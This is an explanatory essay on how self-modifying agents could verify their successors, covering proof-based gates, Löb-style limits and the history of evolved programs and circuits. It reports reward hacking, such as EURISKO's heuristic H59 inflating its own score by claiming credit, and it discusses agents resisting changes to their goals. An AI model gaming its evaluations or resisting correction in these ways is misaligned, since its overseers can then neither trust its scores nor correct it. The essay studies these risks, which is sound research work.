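# Self-modifying agents: the difficulty of proving a successor trustworthy, and the alternatives to evolving one

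## What an agent must know before it replaces its own code

A self-modifying agent is a computer program that pursues a goal and can change its own code. The change may be as small as a faster routine for sorting a list, or it may replace the whole program. Once the new code runs, the old code can no longer correct a mistake. Computer scientists have discussed machines that improve themselves since 1955, when the idea appeared in the proposal for a summer workshop on artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College. Since the early 2000s, a smaller group, many of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, has asked how an agent could know that the program replacing it will still serve the original goal. They are mainly concerned with systems that could become far more capable than their makers. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) observed in *Agent Foundations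 for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that if a system becomes this capable by rewriting itself, its effect on the world depends entirely on whether the original agent reasoned correctly about its own changes.

### Rewriting oneself as building a successor

An agent that runs from a file on a computer could edit the file and restart, or it could write a new program on a second computer, start that program and shut itself down. Either way, a program that the old agent chose now acts in its place, so researchers treat self-modification as a special case of building another agent. The parent is the agent that makes or approves the change, and the successor is the agent that runs afterwards.

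*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a more general reason for this framing. Many textbook models of rational choice put the agent outside its environment, like a person playing a video game who can change the game but can't be rewired by it. A real program runs on hardware inside the world it acts on, so its future self is one more part of its environment. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals the same over time. Their framing also covers ordinary learning, since an agent that has learned for years may differ from its earlier self as much as a newly designed agent would.

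Most changes should leave most of the agent as it was. Take a program whose goal is to deliver parcels on time, and suppose it finds a quicker way to compute routes. It has a reason to swap in the new routine. It has no reason to change what counts as a good delivery, because a successor with some other goal would normally deliver fewer parcels on time, and the parent judges the change by the goal it has now. (There are odd exceptions, such as a third party who rewards the agent for changing its goal.)

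The agent's rule for accepting changes needs the same protection. If the successor checks its own modifications less carefully than the parent did, only the first change gets the parent's level of scrutiny. Small risks also add up. If each change has an independent 1% chance of corrupting the goal, the probability that the goal survives a hundred changes is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Much of the theory therefore concerns agents that approve successors very like themselves, which approve further successors in turn. This is called "tiling", after the identical tiles that repeat across a floor.

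### Simulation, testing and proof

To check a successor, a parent can simulate it in every situation that might arise, test it on a sample of situations, or prove from its code that some property holds in every possible situation.

Simulation works well for simple successors. A heating controller that reads one temperature and switches one boiler has so few cases that an engineer can list them all. Simulation fails when the successor is the better thinker. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. Deep Blue chose its moves by searching a game tree, the branching structure of possible moves, replies and further replies. Its programmers did not know what it would play. If they could have worked that out unaided, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves.

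Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, says that Deep Blue's programmers understood how it searched the game tree, which gave them good grounds to believe that it would choose moves that tend towards winning. Their belief was abstract, in that it covered the direction of play but not any particular move.

More generally, a parent should be able to trust a successor without predicting its particular actions. This is the Vingean principle, a name Soares and Fallenstein trace to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who took it from the writer Vernor Vinge and his remarks on how hard it is for people to foresee what a smarter-than-human mind would do. If the parent could compute in advance what its successor would do in every scenario, the successor would not be smarter than the parent. A slow parent can still run a fast successor's code step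 by step, but it will reach each answer later than the successor would, and it would have to repeat the exercise for every situation the future might hold. People already trust their later selves without such predictions. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a driver visiting a new city plans the route but leaves the individual steps to a later self.

In formal work, the principle restricts the parent's reasoning. The parent may rely on a general statement such as "for every action the successor takes, the successor has first found a proof that the action is safe", but not on a prediction of a specific action, such as "in situation 12 the successor will take action 40". In Arbital's version of the rule, the successor's actions should appear only inside quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists").

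Standard decision theory fits this restriction badly because it assumes an agent that knows every logical consequence of what it knows. If such an agent is told that its successor will act optimally, it can deduce which actions are optimal and so predict them all, and the problem disappears from the model. For this reason, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares turned to agents that reason about their successors by formal proof, according to the abstract reproduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015). They thought it unlikely that real agents would ever act on proofs alone, but they considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

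Testing is appealing in large part because it needs no general theory of the successor. If a successor passes 1,000 tests drawn at random from the situations it will later meet, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than about 0.3% of them. That is enough for many products, but for an agent that will go on to approve its own replacements, even one failure in a thousand may be too many. The figure also holds only if the tests resemble the situations the successor will meet. Soares and Fallenstein doubted that they would, because a very capable system may find plans that its programmers never imagined. In their example, engineers could use existing methods to verify that a military drone follows its rules of engagement, but an artificial general running an entire war would have far more freedom to come up with something unexpected. Some tests also fail outright on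 programs that refer to themselves in certain ways.

When a proof exists, it covers every case, including those nobody thought of. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a small working example. The scheme has a substrate (the system that changes), a proposer (the source of suggested changes) and a gate (the procedure that accepts or rejects them). In the main example, the substrate is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and the code being run can change the interpreter's own rule for applying a function to its arguments. Each proposed change must come with a proof that it is a conservative extension, meaning in effect that whatever worked before still gives the same result. The gate is a small, trusted proof checker.

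One proposal made a number act as multiplication when it appears where a function should be, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24. Ordinary sums kept their values, so (+ 1 2) still gave 3. The gate admitted the change because it came with a proof that it was a conservative extension, meaning that old programs keep their old values. Another proposal would have doubled every numerical result, and the gate refused it because no such proof exists. The example shows that proof-checked self-modification can run on a real machine, but the property it proves is much weaker than a guarantee that a successor will serve a goal in the outside world.

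### What counts as a proof

A formal theory consists of axioms, or starting statements, and rules for deriving further statements from them. A proof is a finite list of statements in which each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that an algorithm must be able to decide whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step obeys the rules. A simple program can therefore check a proof produced by a much more capable agent, even though finding that proof may have taken great ingenuity or luck.

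The most common theory in this subject is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It has a few axioms about adding one, addition and multiplication, and the principle of induction. Induction means that a property holds for every number if it holds for 0, and holds for x + 1 whenever it holds for x. For example, PA proves by induction that 0 + x = x for every x. The case x = 0 is immediate, and if 0 + x = x then 0 + (x + 1) = (0 + x) + 1 = x + 1.

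Peano arithmetic (PA) can express statements about an agent's program, because a program is a string of symbols and we can code any string of symbols as a number. The steps of a computation become a sequence of numbers, and "this program halts and prints 7" becomes a statement about numbers. Proofs are strings of symbols too, so PA can also express statements about what PA proves.

Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is far stronger than Peano arithmetic (PA) and has more than enough power to derive all ordinary mathematics. ZF proves that PA is consistent, meaning that PA never proves both a statement and its negation. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove this about itself, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The theorem applies to every consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic, including ZF.

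Logicians write □φ for "the statement φ is provable in the theory under discussion". It is easy to confuse φ with □φ. "2 + 2 = 4" is a claim about numbers, whereas □(2 + 2 = 4) is a claim that there is a list of symbols that proves 2 + 2 = 4.

The soundness schema connects the two. For each statement φ, it contains the statement □φ → φ, "if the theory proves φ, then φ is true". An example is "if PA proves that 7 is prime, then 7 is prime". Soundness is stronger than consistency, since a consistent theory can still prove something false.

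Suppose the successor acts only after proving in PA that its action is safe, and the parent has confirmed this by reading the successor's code. The parent then knows □(the action is safe), but to conclude that the action is safe, it needs an instance of the soundness schema. A parent that reasons in ZF can draw this conclusion because ZF proves the whole schema for PA. A parent that reasons in PA mostly cannot, because of Löb's theorem.

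### Rice's theorem and the engineer's way round it

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, seems to threaten any attempt to prove things about programs. It concerns behavioural properties, which depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and not on how the program is written. "Prints 0 whatever the input" is behavioural, while "has fewer than a hundred lines" is not. Rice proved that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

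Suppose an algorithm could always determine whether a program prints 0 on every input. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P to the end, discards the result, and then prints 0. The new program prints 0 on every input exactly when P halts, so we could use the algorithm to determine whether P halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program. Similar constructions show that no algorithm can always determine whether a program has the other behavioural properties, including "never harms the parent's goal".

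The impossibility applies to an algorithm that must give the right answer for all programs. An engineer who wants a reliable program can write programs whose structure she understands and discard the ones she cannot analyse. She can know, for example, that a loop that repeats a terminating step exactly ten times will finish. A gate can work the same way by accepting a change only when it receives a valid proof that the new program has the required property. If the underlying theory is sound, the gate never admits a program that lacks the property. But it also rejects good programs for which nobody has found a proof, so a self-modifying agent with a strict gate may miss many real improvements.

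### Genetic algorithms and principle-based designs

How much that difficulty matters depends on where the candidate programs come from. A genetic algorithm is a search that randomly varies a population of candidates, scores them, breeds from the best, and repeats. To find a program that sorts lists, one might start with a hundred crude programs, alter each at random or splice pairs together, run them all on some sample lists, keep the twenty that sort best, refill the population with their offspring, and repeat the process several thousand times. The algorithm needs a way to score candidates but not an explanation of why a candidate scores well, so the winner may sort every list correctly or only lists like those in the sample.

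The makers of a principle-based design can explain why it should work. Soares and Fallenstein say that a formal understanding of a system should include precisely what problem the system is meant to solve and why this particular system should be expected to solve it. For example, one way to sort a list is to swap any two neighbours that are in the wrong order until no such neighbours remain. Each swap reduces the number of out-of-order pairs in the list by one, so the process must stop. When it stops, no neighbours are out of order, so the whole list is sorted. This argument covers every finite list, including lists that no one has tried.

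Deep Blue fits the same description less fully. The rules of chess define checkmate and the tree of legal moves exactly, so it is clear why looking ahead should help, even though the full tree is too large for any computer to search. Its programmers could not prove that it would beat Kasparov, but they could explain what it was searching for and why the search should lead to stronger moves.

The two approaches can be combined. In Amin's scheme, the proposer may be a person, a language model or a search procedure, so a genetic algorithm could in principle generate the candidates, with a proof checker controlling which of them run. But a random change to a program doesn't come with a proof, so somebody would still have to find one.

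## Genetic algorithms and early self-rewriting programs, 1965 to 2002

The British statistician Irving John Good made the best-known early argument that machines might improve themselves. In a 1965 passage that Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

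In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) guessed that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry and that people would understand its behaviour at least in part, through a theory of how the brain works. He thought ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and he declined to guess what principles they would use.

### EURISKO

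In 1976, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived one of the first programs to change its own methods. His earlier program AM had found mathematical concepts by making small changes to the code that defined known ones. It eventually stalled, apparently because it could not find new heuristics (rules of thumb about what to try next) for the fields it had opened up. Lenat's *EURISKO*, published in 1983, describes a program that worked on its own heuristics the same way it worked on numbers or ships. One heuristic could examine another, alter it, or create a new one.

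In an example Lenat gives, a heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times, so another heuristic led EURISKO to make it more general by replacing an AND in its conditions with an OR. The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it was not useful any more often. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. It tried these out, recorded how they did, and eventually kept two, one of which was a rule against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions.

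EURISKO rated its heuristics from 0 to 1,000 according to how useful they had been. One of the first heuristics it created, H59, soon reached 999, and Lenat couldn't at first see why. He found that H59 did no useful work but added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture.

The fault was hard to fix because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code and could also have changed any safeguard that Lenat added. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify, so EURISKO could no longer improve the code that kept the scores accurate. Another heuristic rated all machine-made heuristics as terrible and marked them for deletion. By luck, it was one of the first that EURISKO chose to delete.

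Lenat had also hoped EURISKO would improve its main control loop, and he stored the loop in a form the program could edit. He reported that this had always resulted in bugs.

EURISKO's most famous success was in a wargame, Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players design a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO varied the design, simulated battles, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. The variations were random at first, but the design rules soon began to guide them. The resulting fleet of 96 ships won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers then changed the game's rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a quite different fleet.

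Much of EURISKO's advantage came from loopholes in the rules. A hit on the crew cut their number to the next power of ten below, so 370 became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew and gave them 101, so they still had enough after the first hit left 100. Lenat didn't mind, since he wanted to win the tournament, not to learn about real naval warfare.

Lenat went through EURISKO's output about every twelve hours of running time, removed heuristics he thought were wrong, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He credited about 60% of the win to himself and 40% to the program.

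### Schmidhuber's proposal to evolve evolution

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a more thoroughly evolutionary approach in his 1987 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning, or on learning how to learn*. He started from genetic programming, a genetic algorithm whose candidates are programs. In the abstract, which Langdon reproduces in a bibliography of the field, Schmidhuber argued that a few algorithms cannot capture the essence of learning and that a learner needs many strategies, each suited to its own context.

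In an ordinary genetic algorithm, a programmer writes the procedure that alters and combines the candidates, and it stays fixed throughout. Schmidhuber proposed breeding this procedure too. In outline, a second genetic algorithm keeps a population of breeding procedures and scores each one by the quality of the programs it breeds. A third can breed better procedures for the second, and so on.

Computing time rises very quickly with each added level. If testing one program takes a second, a run that tests 5,000 programs takes about 83 minutes. A second level that tests 5,000 breeding procedures, with a full run for each, would take about 290 days on the same computer. A third level would take nearly 4,000 years. Adding levels also doesn't correct a bad scoring method, because the scores at every level depend on how the programs at the bottom perform.

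In slides for a talk, Schmidhuber (2017) called his 1987 thesis the first concrete design for recursively self-improving AI. That is his own assessment, and EURISKO had already been rewriting its heuristics for several years when the thesis appeared. The slides describe a framework around the self-modifying code that lets only "useful" modifications run or survive, so the framework can be no better than its measure of usefulness.

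### Thompson's tone detector

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex set out to evolve a circuit on a real chip, with a score as the only guide. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, whose internal connections a computer can reset by writing to its memory. The circuit was meant to tell a tone of 1 kHz (1,000 cycles a second) from one of 10 kHz, with a steady output of 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

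This would be easy with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor to time the input, but Thompson allowed neither. The circuit had to fit in 100 cells in a corner of the chip. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while a cycle of the input lasts roughly 100,000 times as long. Many people thought it couldn't work.

A string of 1,800 bits determined the settings of all 100 cells. Thompson began with 50 random strings. The computer loaded each one onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and recorded the output voltage. The score was essentially the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. The computer copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49 from parents that had scored well, changing an average of 2.7 bits in each.

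The best of the original 50 circuits produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500 it could distinguish the tones, and the last stray spikes in the output disappeared around generation 4,100. The experiment ran for 5,000 generations and took two to three weeks.

To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson froze cells at constant values and unfroze any that turned out to matter, which left only 32 cells unfrozen. Some of them had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he froze them, and much worse in one case. He suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

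The circuit worked perfectly across the 10 °C range that the chip had experienced during evolution. It began to make errors when Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. When he loaded the same string into a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another hundred generations of evolution restored perfect performance there.

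### An oscillator that turned out to be a radio

In 2002, Bird and Layzell reported an even odder result in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. Layzell had tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. He gave the genetic algorithm ten transistors but no capacitors, which normally set the timing. The transistors sat on a test rig he called the Evolvable Motherboard, where a computer could connect them in any combination by setting a grid of switches.

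Random networks of transistors hardly ever oscillate. In early trials Layzell rewarded only oscillation, and evolution never got started. He therefore rewarded any strong output, even if it was just noise. If a is the strength of the output and f its average frequency in cycles per second, the score was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (25,000 − |25,000 − f|)

when f was above 60, and just a otherwise. Here k is a constant, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings spread over two thousandths of a second. The ratio f_min / f_max is 1 for a perfectly steady signal, and the last bracket is largest when f is exactly 25,000.

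Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency jumped about. They seem to have been amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs, and those signals were steady enough over two thousandths of a second to earn a good score. The metal tracks of the rig's circuit board acted as an aerial. The score depended only on the output signal, whether the circuit had generated it or picked it up from the air.

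Even some of the real oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that used the oscilloscope as one of their parts and failed without it. If he swapped the transistors for supposedly identical ones, the frequency could change by as much as 30%. Bird and Layzell struggled to work out exactly how the circuits operated, and a simulated version did not oscillate.

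### How common such cases are

Researchers had mostly passed on stories like these by word of mouth until Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected some in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They asked for stories on mailing lists for people who work on digital evolution (evolution carried out in a computer), received 90 submissions, and published 32 anecdotes representing the work of over 50 researchers. The researchers who submitted the chosen stories became co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand.

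In many of the stories, the score rewarded something other than what the researcher wanted, or evolution exploited bugs nobody knew about. In other, happier stories, evolution found solutions that went beyond what the experimenter thought possible or that closely resembled ones in nature.

The collection shows that such surprises have occurred in many laboratories and on many kinds of problem. But the organisers asked for surprises and then picked what they called the "greatest hits", so the collection can't show how often surprises happen in a typical run. Lehman and colleagues also acknowledge that surprise is subjective, and that many of the results look predictable once explained.

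### Why hidden defects survive

A genetic algorithm selects candidates by score alone. Lehman and colleagues mention a natural score for a walking robot, the distance it travels before it falls. Under that score, a robot that lurches forward for 20 metres and collapses beats one that walks steadily for 19. Selection favours whatever raises the score, including tricks that the experimenter would have ruled out if he had thought of them. It also can't remove a fault that the score doesn't penalise.

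Suppose a program gives a wrong answer to 1 input in every 10,000. Its chance of passing a single random test is 0.9999, and its chance of passing 1,000 independent tests is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. A tester would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of catching the fault. In use, the program will get about 100 of every million inputs wrong.

Selection can even favour the defective program. For example, a program might run 1% faster because it leaves out a safety check, and the score might give equal weight to speed and accuracy. Nine times out of ten, the tests miss the fault, so the faulty program gets full marks for accuracy and wins on speed. When the tests do expose the fault, they usually catch one error in 1,000 tests, and the faulty program still wins because this lowers its accuracy mark by only 0.1%, less than it gains from speed.

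More tests would solve this problem, because each test has the same small chance of triggering the fault. But if the soldering iron was plugged in during every test, more tests under the same conditions would not have revealed that the circuit depended on it.

The Eurisko heuristic H59 shows the further danger that a candidate able to edit its own score doesn't need to pass the tests. Such cases later became part of the argument against relying on evolved designs for powerful systems.

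### What evolution did well

Evolution also found things that engineers had missed. To design Thompson's circuit on paper, an engineer would have to solve equations for the electrical interactions of every piece of metal and silicon in it. Since nobody can do that in practice, engineers divide a circuit into modules and restrict how the modules affect each other. This makes the circuit understandable but rules out most of the circuits that the chip could form. Evolution can search all of those circuits because it doesn't require a theory of how the solution will work. Thompson thought that his circuit used much less silicon than a human design would have needed, though he admitted that a brilliant designer might prove him wrong.

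Layzell's ten successful runs produced the first oscillators evolved directly in hardware to reach their target frequencies. The oscillators used no capacitors, which are hard to build into chips at large sizes. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reported that several evolutionary algorithms had produced designs that other inventors had already patented. In the wargame, the designers' computer model had recommended about 20 huge ships, and most of the human players in 1981 brought fleets like that. EURISKO beat them with a fleet that few people would have considered.

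Random changes work much worse on ordinary software than on circuits like these. Lenat found that a random change to a large program usually breaks it, and EURISKO could improve code only when he had divided it into small pieces, each with a known purpose. Many recent systems avoid this difficulty by having a language model suggest the changes.

Thompson proposed making evolved circuits more dependable by testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit that relied on the quirks of one chip would score badly. He warned that this might not work, because no set of tests could include every combination of conditions. Bird and Layzell pointed out that restricting what evolution may use can also make circuits easier to understand, but gives up some of the unconventional designs that made evolution attractive.

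## The argument for designs whose workings can be explained, 2001 to 2014

Lenat could delete a bad heuristic from EURISKO and Thompson could reload his chip, but people who argued against evolved designs were mostly thinking of systems whose makers might not be able to correct a mistake. They developed their argument in a few texts between 2001 and 2014, most of them by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) recounts that he began in 2000 by trying to build a superintelligent machine, realised in 2001 that it would not necessarily be friendly, and realised in 2003 that making it friendly would be hard.

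Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* for advanced systems that benefit people and do not harm them, and he argued against breeding such systems by evolution. In a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky (2006) extended the criticism to researchers who pile up algorithms that happen to work, much as natural selection keeps lucky mutations, without deeply understanding the combined system. He also wrote an essay on the ethics of AI with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which they ask whether people can inspect a program's reasons. Soares and Fallenstein, in MIRI's 2014 agenda, mention evolution mainly to cite Bird and Layzell's accidental radio as a warning against relying on tests.

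These texts make three claims that are easy to confuse, though each could be true without the others: an evolved program is hard to inspect, its goals may match the score used to select it only under test conditions, and errors compound when an agent modifies itself many times.

### Whether anyone can inspect the program

In *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) imagine a bank that uses a machine-learning program to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank answers that the program is never given an applicant's race. But the program's approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and in a test with ten applicants whom human judges consider equally qualified, it accepts the white ones and rejects the black ones.

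If the program is a complicated neural network (a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights) or the product of a genetic algorithm, it may be nearly impossible to find out why it does this, or even how. An auditor has a better chance with a decision tree, a branching series of questions, such as "Is the income above $40,000?", in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. The auditor can follow a rejected applicant down the tree, and might find that a question about addresses leads to rejection for people who were born in or used to live in very poor areas. Bostrom and Yudkowsky say much the same of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams showing how facts affect each other's probability.

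MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) quotes Nusser's 2009 observation that readable methods, such as decision trees, usually predict less well than methods that are hard to interpret, such as neural networks. Nusser added that people in safety-related fields are suspicious of "black box" methods even when these are very accurate on the available data, because nobody can prove that they will do well on every combination of inputs.

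An evolved program can still be readable. A genetic algorithm can evolve decision trees, and a tree with five questions is easy to follow however it was made, while most auditors couldn't follow one with 50,000 questions even if a person had written it. But a genetic algorithm doesn't tend to produce readable programs unless the score rewards them.

Inspection matters even more for an agent that works in many fields than it does for the bank. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare such an agent with a toaster. The toaster's designer pictures people toasting bread, and if someone puts cloth in it instead, it may catch fire. A general agent will keep meeting situations that nobody pictured, and by the Vingean principle its makers can't list its actions in advance. They can only check what it is trying to do, for example whether it searches for plans whose consequences will not harm people. To check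 that, somebody has to find the search inside the program and read what it is searching for. Without such a check, the makers would have no basis for promising that the agent is safe.

### Goals that match the score only in the test

Suppose an experimenter copies a general-purpose AI, mutates the copies at random, and keeps the ones that play the best chess. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that this selection would favor a mutation that breaks a feature not used in chess, if the mutation frees some computing time. Over many generations, ways of thinking that work only for chess would replace more general ones. If the original program cared about people, that would probably disappear too.

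Yudkowsky also rejected the popular idea that evolution automatically gives a program a will to survive and reproduce. In the chess contest, the program's pawns are under constant threat, but its code is threatened only when it loses. It would therefore evolve an instinct to protect its pawns but not its memory. Even if it began with an explicit wish to reproduce and played chess only for that reason, evolution would reduce that wish to a drive to win, which produces the same moves with less machinery.

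Humans are the obvious example of how selection shapes the goals of an intelligent creature. Natural selection made sex pleasant because sex led to children. Soares and Fallenstein point out that people now understand this and still don't decide that contraception is abhorrent. So a creature can know what it was selected for and have no wish to do better by that standard. This is only one case, though, and no experimenter was watching and adjusting the selection criteria.

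Yudkowsky conceded that careful experimenters could do better. They could start with a program that has a detailed picture of friendliness and test it in many situations, so that any simple mutation of the picture would fail at least one test. They could exclude the goal system from mutation and vary only small components, each with its own narrow job and test. Or the program could screen each mutation for harmful effects beforehand, which would take little computation compared with simulating a whole mind. He still thought that no set of tests could be as varied as the real world, and that, given enough time, some complicated mutation might get past the protections. He hoped that people would have stopped using blind evolution by then.

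These concessions narrow the claim considerably. It is strongest against evolving a whole agent by blind mutation under a narrow score, a method Yudkowsky would have used only as a last resort, if the world was already being destroyed.

### Errors that compound

The phrase "given enough time" leads to the claim about compounding. Let p be the chance that one self-modification damages the agent's goal for good. If the chances are independent, the goal survives n modifications with probability

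(1 − p)ⁿ

If each modification carries a 1% risk of failure, the chance of surviving a hundred modifications is 37%, and the chance of surviving 500 is about 0.7%. For a 90% chance of surviving a million modifications, the risk from each would have to be about one in ten million. To show with 95% confidence that a modification's risk is that low, a tester would need to run about 30 million random tests without a failure, and would have to repeat them for every modification.

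The result depends heavily on the errors being independent. Suppose errors can have only one cause, such as a false axiom in the agent's proof checker, and there is a 1% chance that the axiom is false and ruins every change. Each change still has a 1% chance of going wrong, but the goal survives all hundred changes with probability 99%. If instead exactly one of the hundred changes is bound to go wrong, and each is equally likely to be the one, the chance per change is again 1%, but the goal never survives.

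The risk may also change from one modification to the next. If an agent gets better at checking and halves its risk with every modification, starting from 1%, the goal has about a 98% chance of surviving any number of them. If its checking gets worse and the risk rises steadily from 1% to 3% over a hundred modifications, the chance is only about 13%.

The assumption that each change carries an independent risk is most plausible for blind mutation. The computer draws each random change without regard to the previous one, so a feature that no test protects faces a similar risk in every generation. The assumption is much less plausible for an agent that sends every change through the same proof checker. If the checker, its axioms and the property it checks are all right, no bad change gets through, but if one of them is wrong, a hundred changes may share the same fault. The best reason for wanting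 proofs, it seems to me, is that they in effect replace a risk at every step with a single risk at the start, though hardware faults can still occur at any step.

The formula also treats every error as permanent, but the next version can replace a slow sorting routine. A damaged goal is more likely to last, because the successor judges further changes by that goal and sees no reason to restore the old one.

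### Knowing the problem and knowing why the design solves it

Civil engineers can promise that a bridge will carry 30-ton vehicles because they choose a structure they can analyse and add a safety margin. Yudkowsky contrasted them with the alchemists, who could not explain why their recipes should turn lead into gold rather than gold into lead. He thought some early hopes for neural networks had been closer to alchemy, and he feared that researchers would be just as vague about why their programs should be friendly. He added that not knowing how to build a friendly AI isn't deadly as long as people recognise that they don't know how.

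Soares and Fallenstein wanted developers to know what problem a system solves and why the system solves it. Nobody can explain why a smarter-than-human system works until there is a practical design for one, but Soares and Fallenstein thought people could start defining the problem immediately, and they took the history of computer chess as their model.

In an 1836 essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine with a person hidden inside, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess. He knew about Charles Babbage's calculating machine, and reasoned that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before. In chess, he argued, no move follows necessarily from the position, and even if one player's moves did, the opponent's would not.

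In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon described an ideal solution. A machine with unlimited time could draw the tree of all possible games, label each finished game a win, a loss or a draw, and work backwards. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent. It is lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent, and otherwise it is a draw. By repeating this up the tree, the machine would find a best move in every position.

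No computer can build the whole tree, but programmers can use the idea to understand what their shortcuts are for. A program that looks four moves ahead and counts the pieces is estimating the label that the full calculation would give. Its programmer can look for cases where the estimate will be wrong, such as when a queen is about to be captured on the fifth move, and make the program search further in those cases. Soares and Fallenstein argued that it would have been hard to justify confidence in any such shortcut before people understood trees and backtracking. They wanted similar foundations for general intelligence, because without them developers would have to judge their systems by intuition. Such systems might become superintelligent for reasons that nobody quite understood, but they thought it unlikely that anyone could then align them with human interests.

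Chess is easier than the general problem the agenda addresses, because chess has exact rules and an exact definition of winning. In the agenda's harder example, an agent's goal is simply to make diamond, which its programmers define as a certain arrangement of atoms. If the agent comes to model the world in terms of quantum physics, somebody still has to say which parts of the new model count as atoms.

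### Objections and replies

According to *Ethics of artificial intelligence*, a Wikipedia article copied on doc.surf, Bostrom and Yudkowsky preferred decision trees, while Chris Santos-Lang favoured machine learning because he thought the norms of any age must be free to change. For example, a program with fixed rules would go on applying a lending rule that most people thought fair in 1950 but that may look unjust today.

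Yudkowsky also wanted room for change. In 2001 he wrote that a truly perfect Friendly AI would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers had misunderstood what that was, and would redesign itself if somebody later found a better philosophy. Explicit rules can also include a procedure for changing them, as most constitutions do. The disagreement is mainly about what should control the changes. In a system that learns, norms can shift with the data or the score whether or not anybody approves. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also saw some value in slow change, noting that judges follow precedent partly so that people who sign a contract know how a court will enforce it.

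Another objection is that a wrong explicit design is worse than a learned one. If programmers misunderstand what they want and write the goal by hand, the agent will pursue the wrong thing. An agent trained or bred on examples of good behaviour has some chance of learning what they meant but could not put into words. An evolved program may also cope better with a corrupted disk than a lean formal program. Self-modification strengthens the objection, because a check on modifications that perfectly preserves the agent's goal will also preserve a mistaken one.

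Soares and Fallenstein accepted much of this. They thought it implausible that anyone could write out human intentions in full, even for simple tasks. But programmers can specify a system that learns to recognise cats in pictures, even though nobody can write down a good rule for doing so. In their agenda, they therefore proposed that agents learn what to value, within a design that people understand. An agent could still learn the wrong values. If the "good" examples all show happy people, the simplest rule that fits them may be that human-shaped things with happy expressions are good, and the agent might build large numbers of smiling animatronic figures. Soares and Fallenstein called for a learner that notices such gaps in its examples and asks its operators about them. They also called for agents that accept correction, because an agent normally has a reason to resist changes to its goal.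 They had no full solution to either problem.

One advantage of a written goal is that people can read and criticise it before the agent runs, though this only helps if they spot its mistakes.

The charge that nobody knew the principles was harder to answer. Yudkowsky took seriously the worry that people who tackled the problem too early would fail, or would produce "anti-science instead of science". He replied that the necessary knowledge seemed to exist, but was scattered across decision theory, probability theory, evolutionary biology and several other fields, so researchers would need years of full-time study to use it. He doubted that a large, sudden increase in funding would help. He also pointed out that people may need a solution before they are ready to find one, and that life had once seemed beyond the reach of science, even to the eminent physicist Lord Kelvin.

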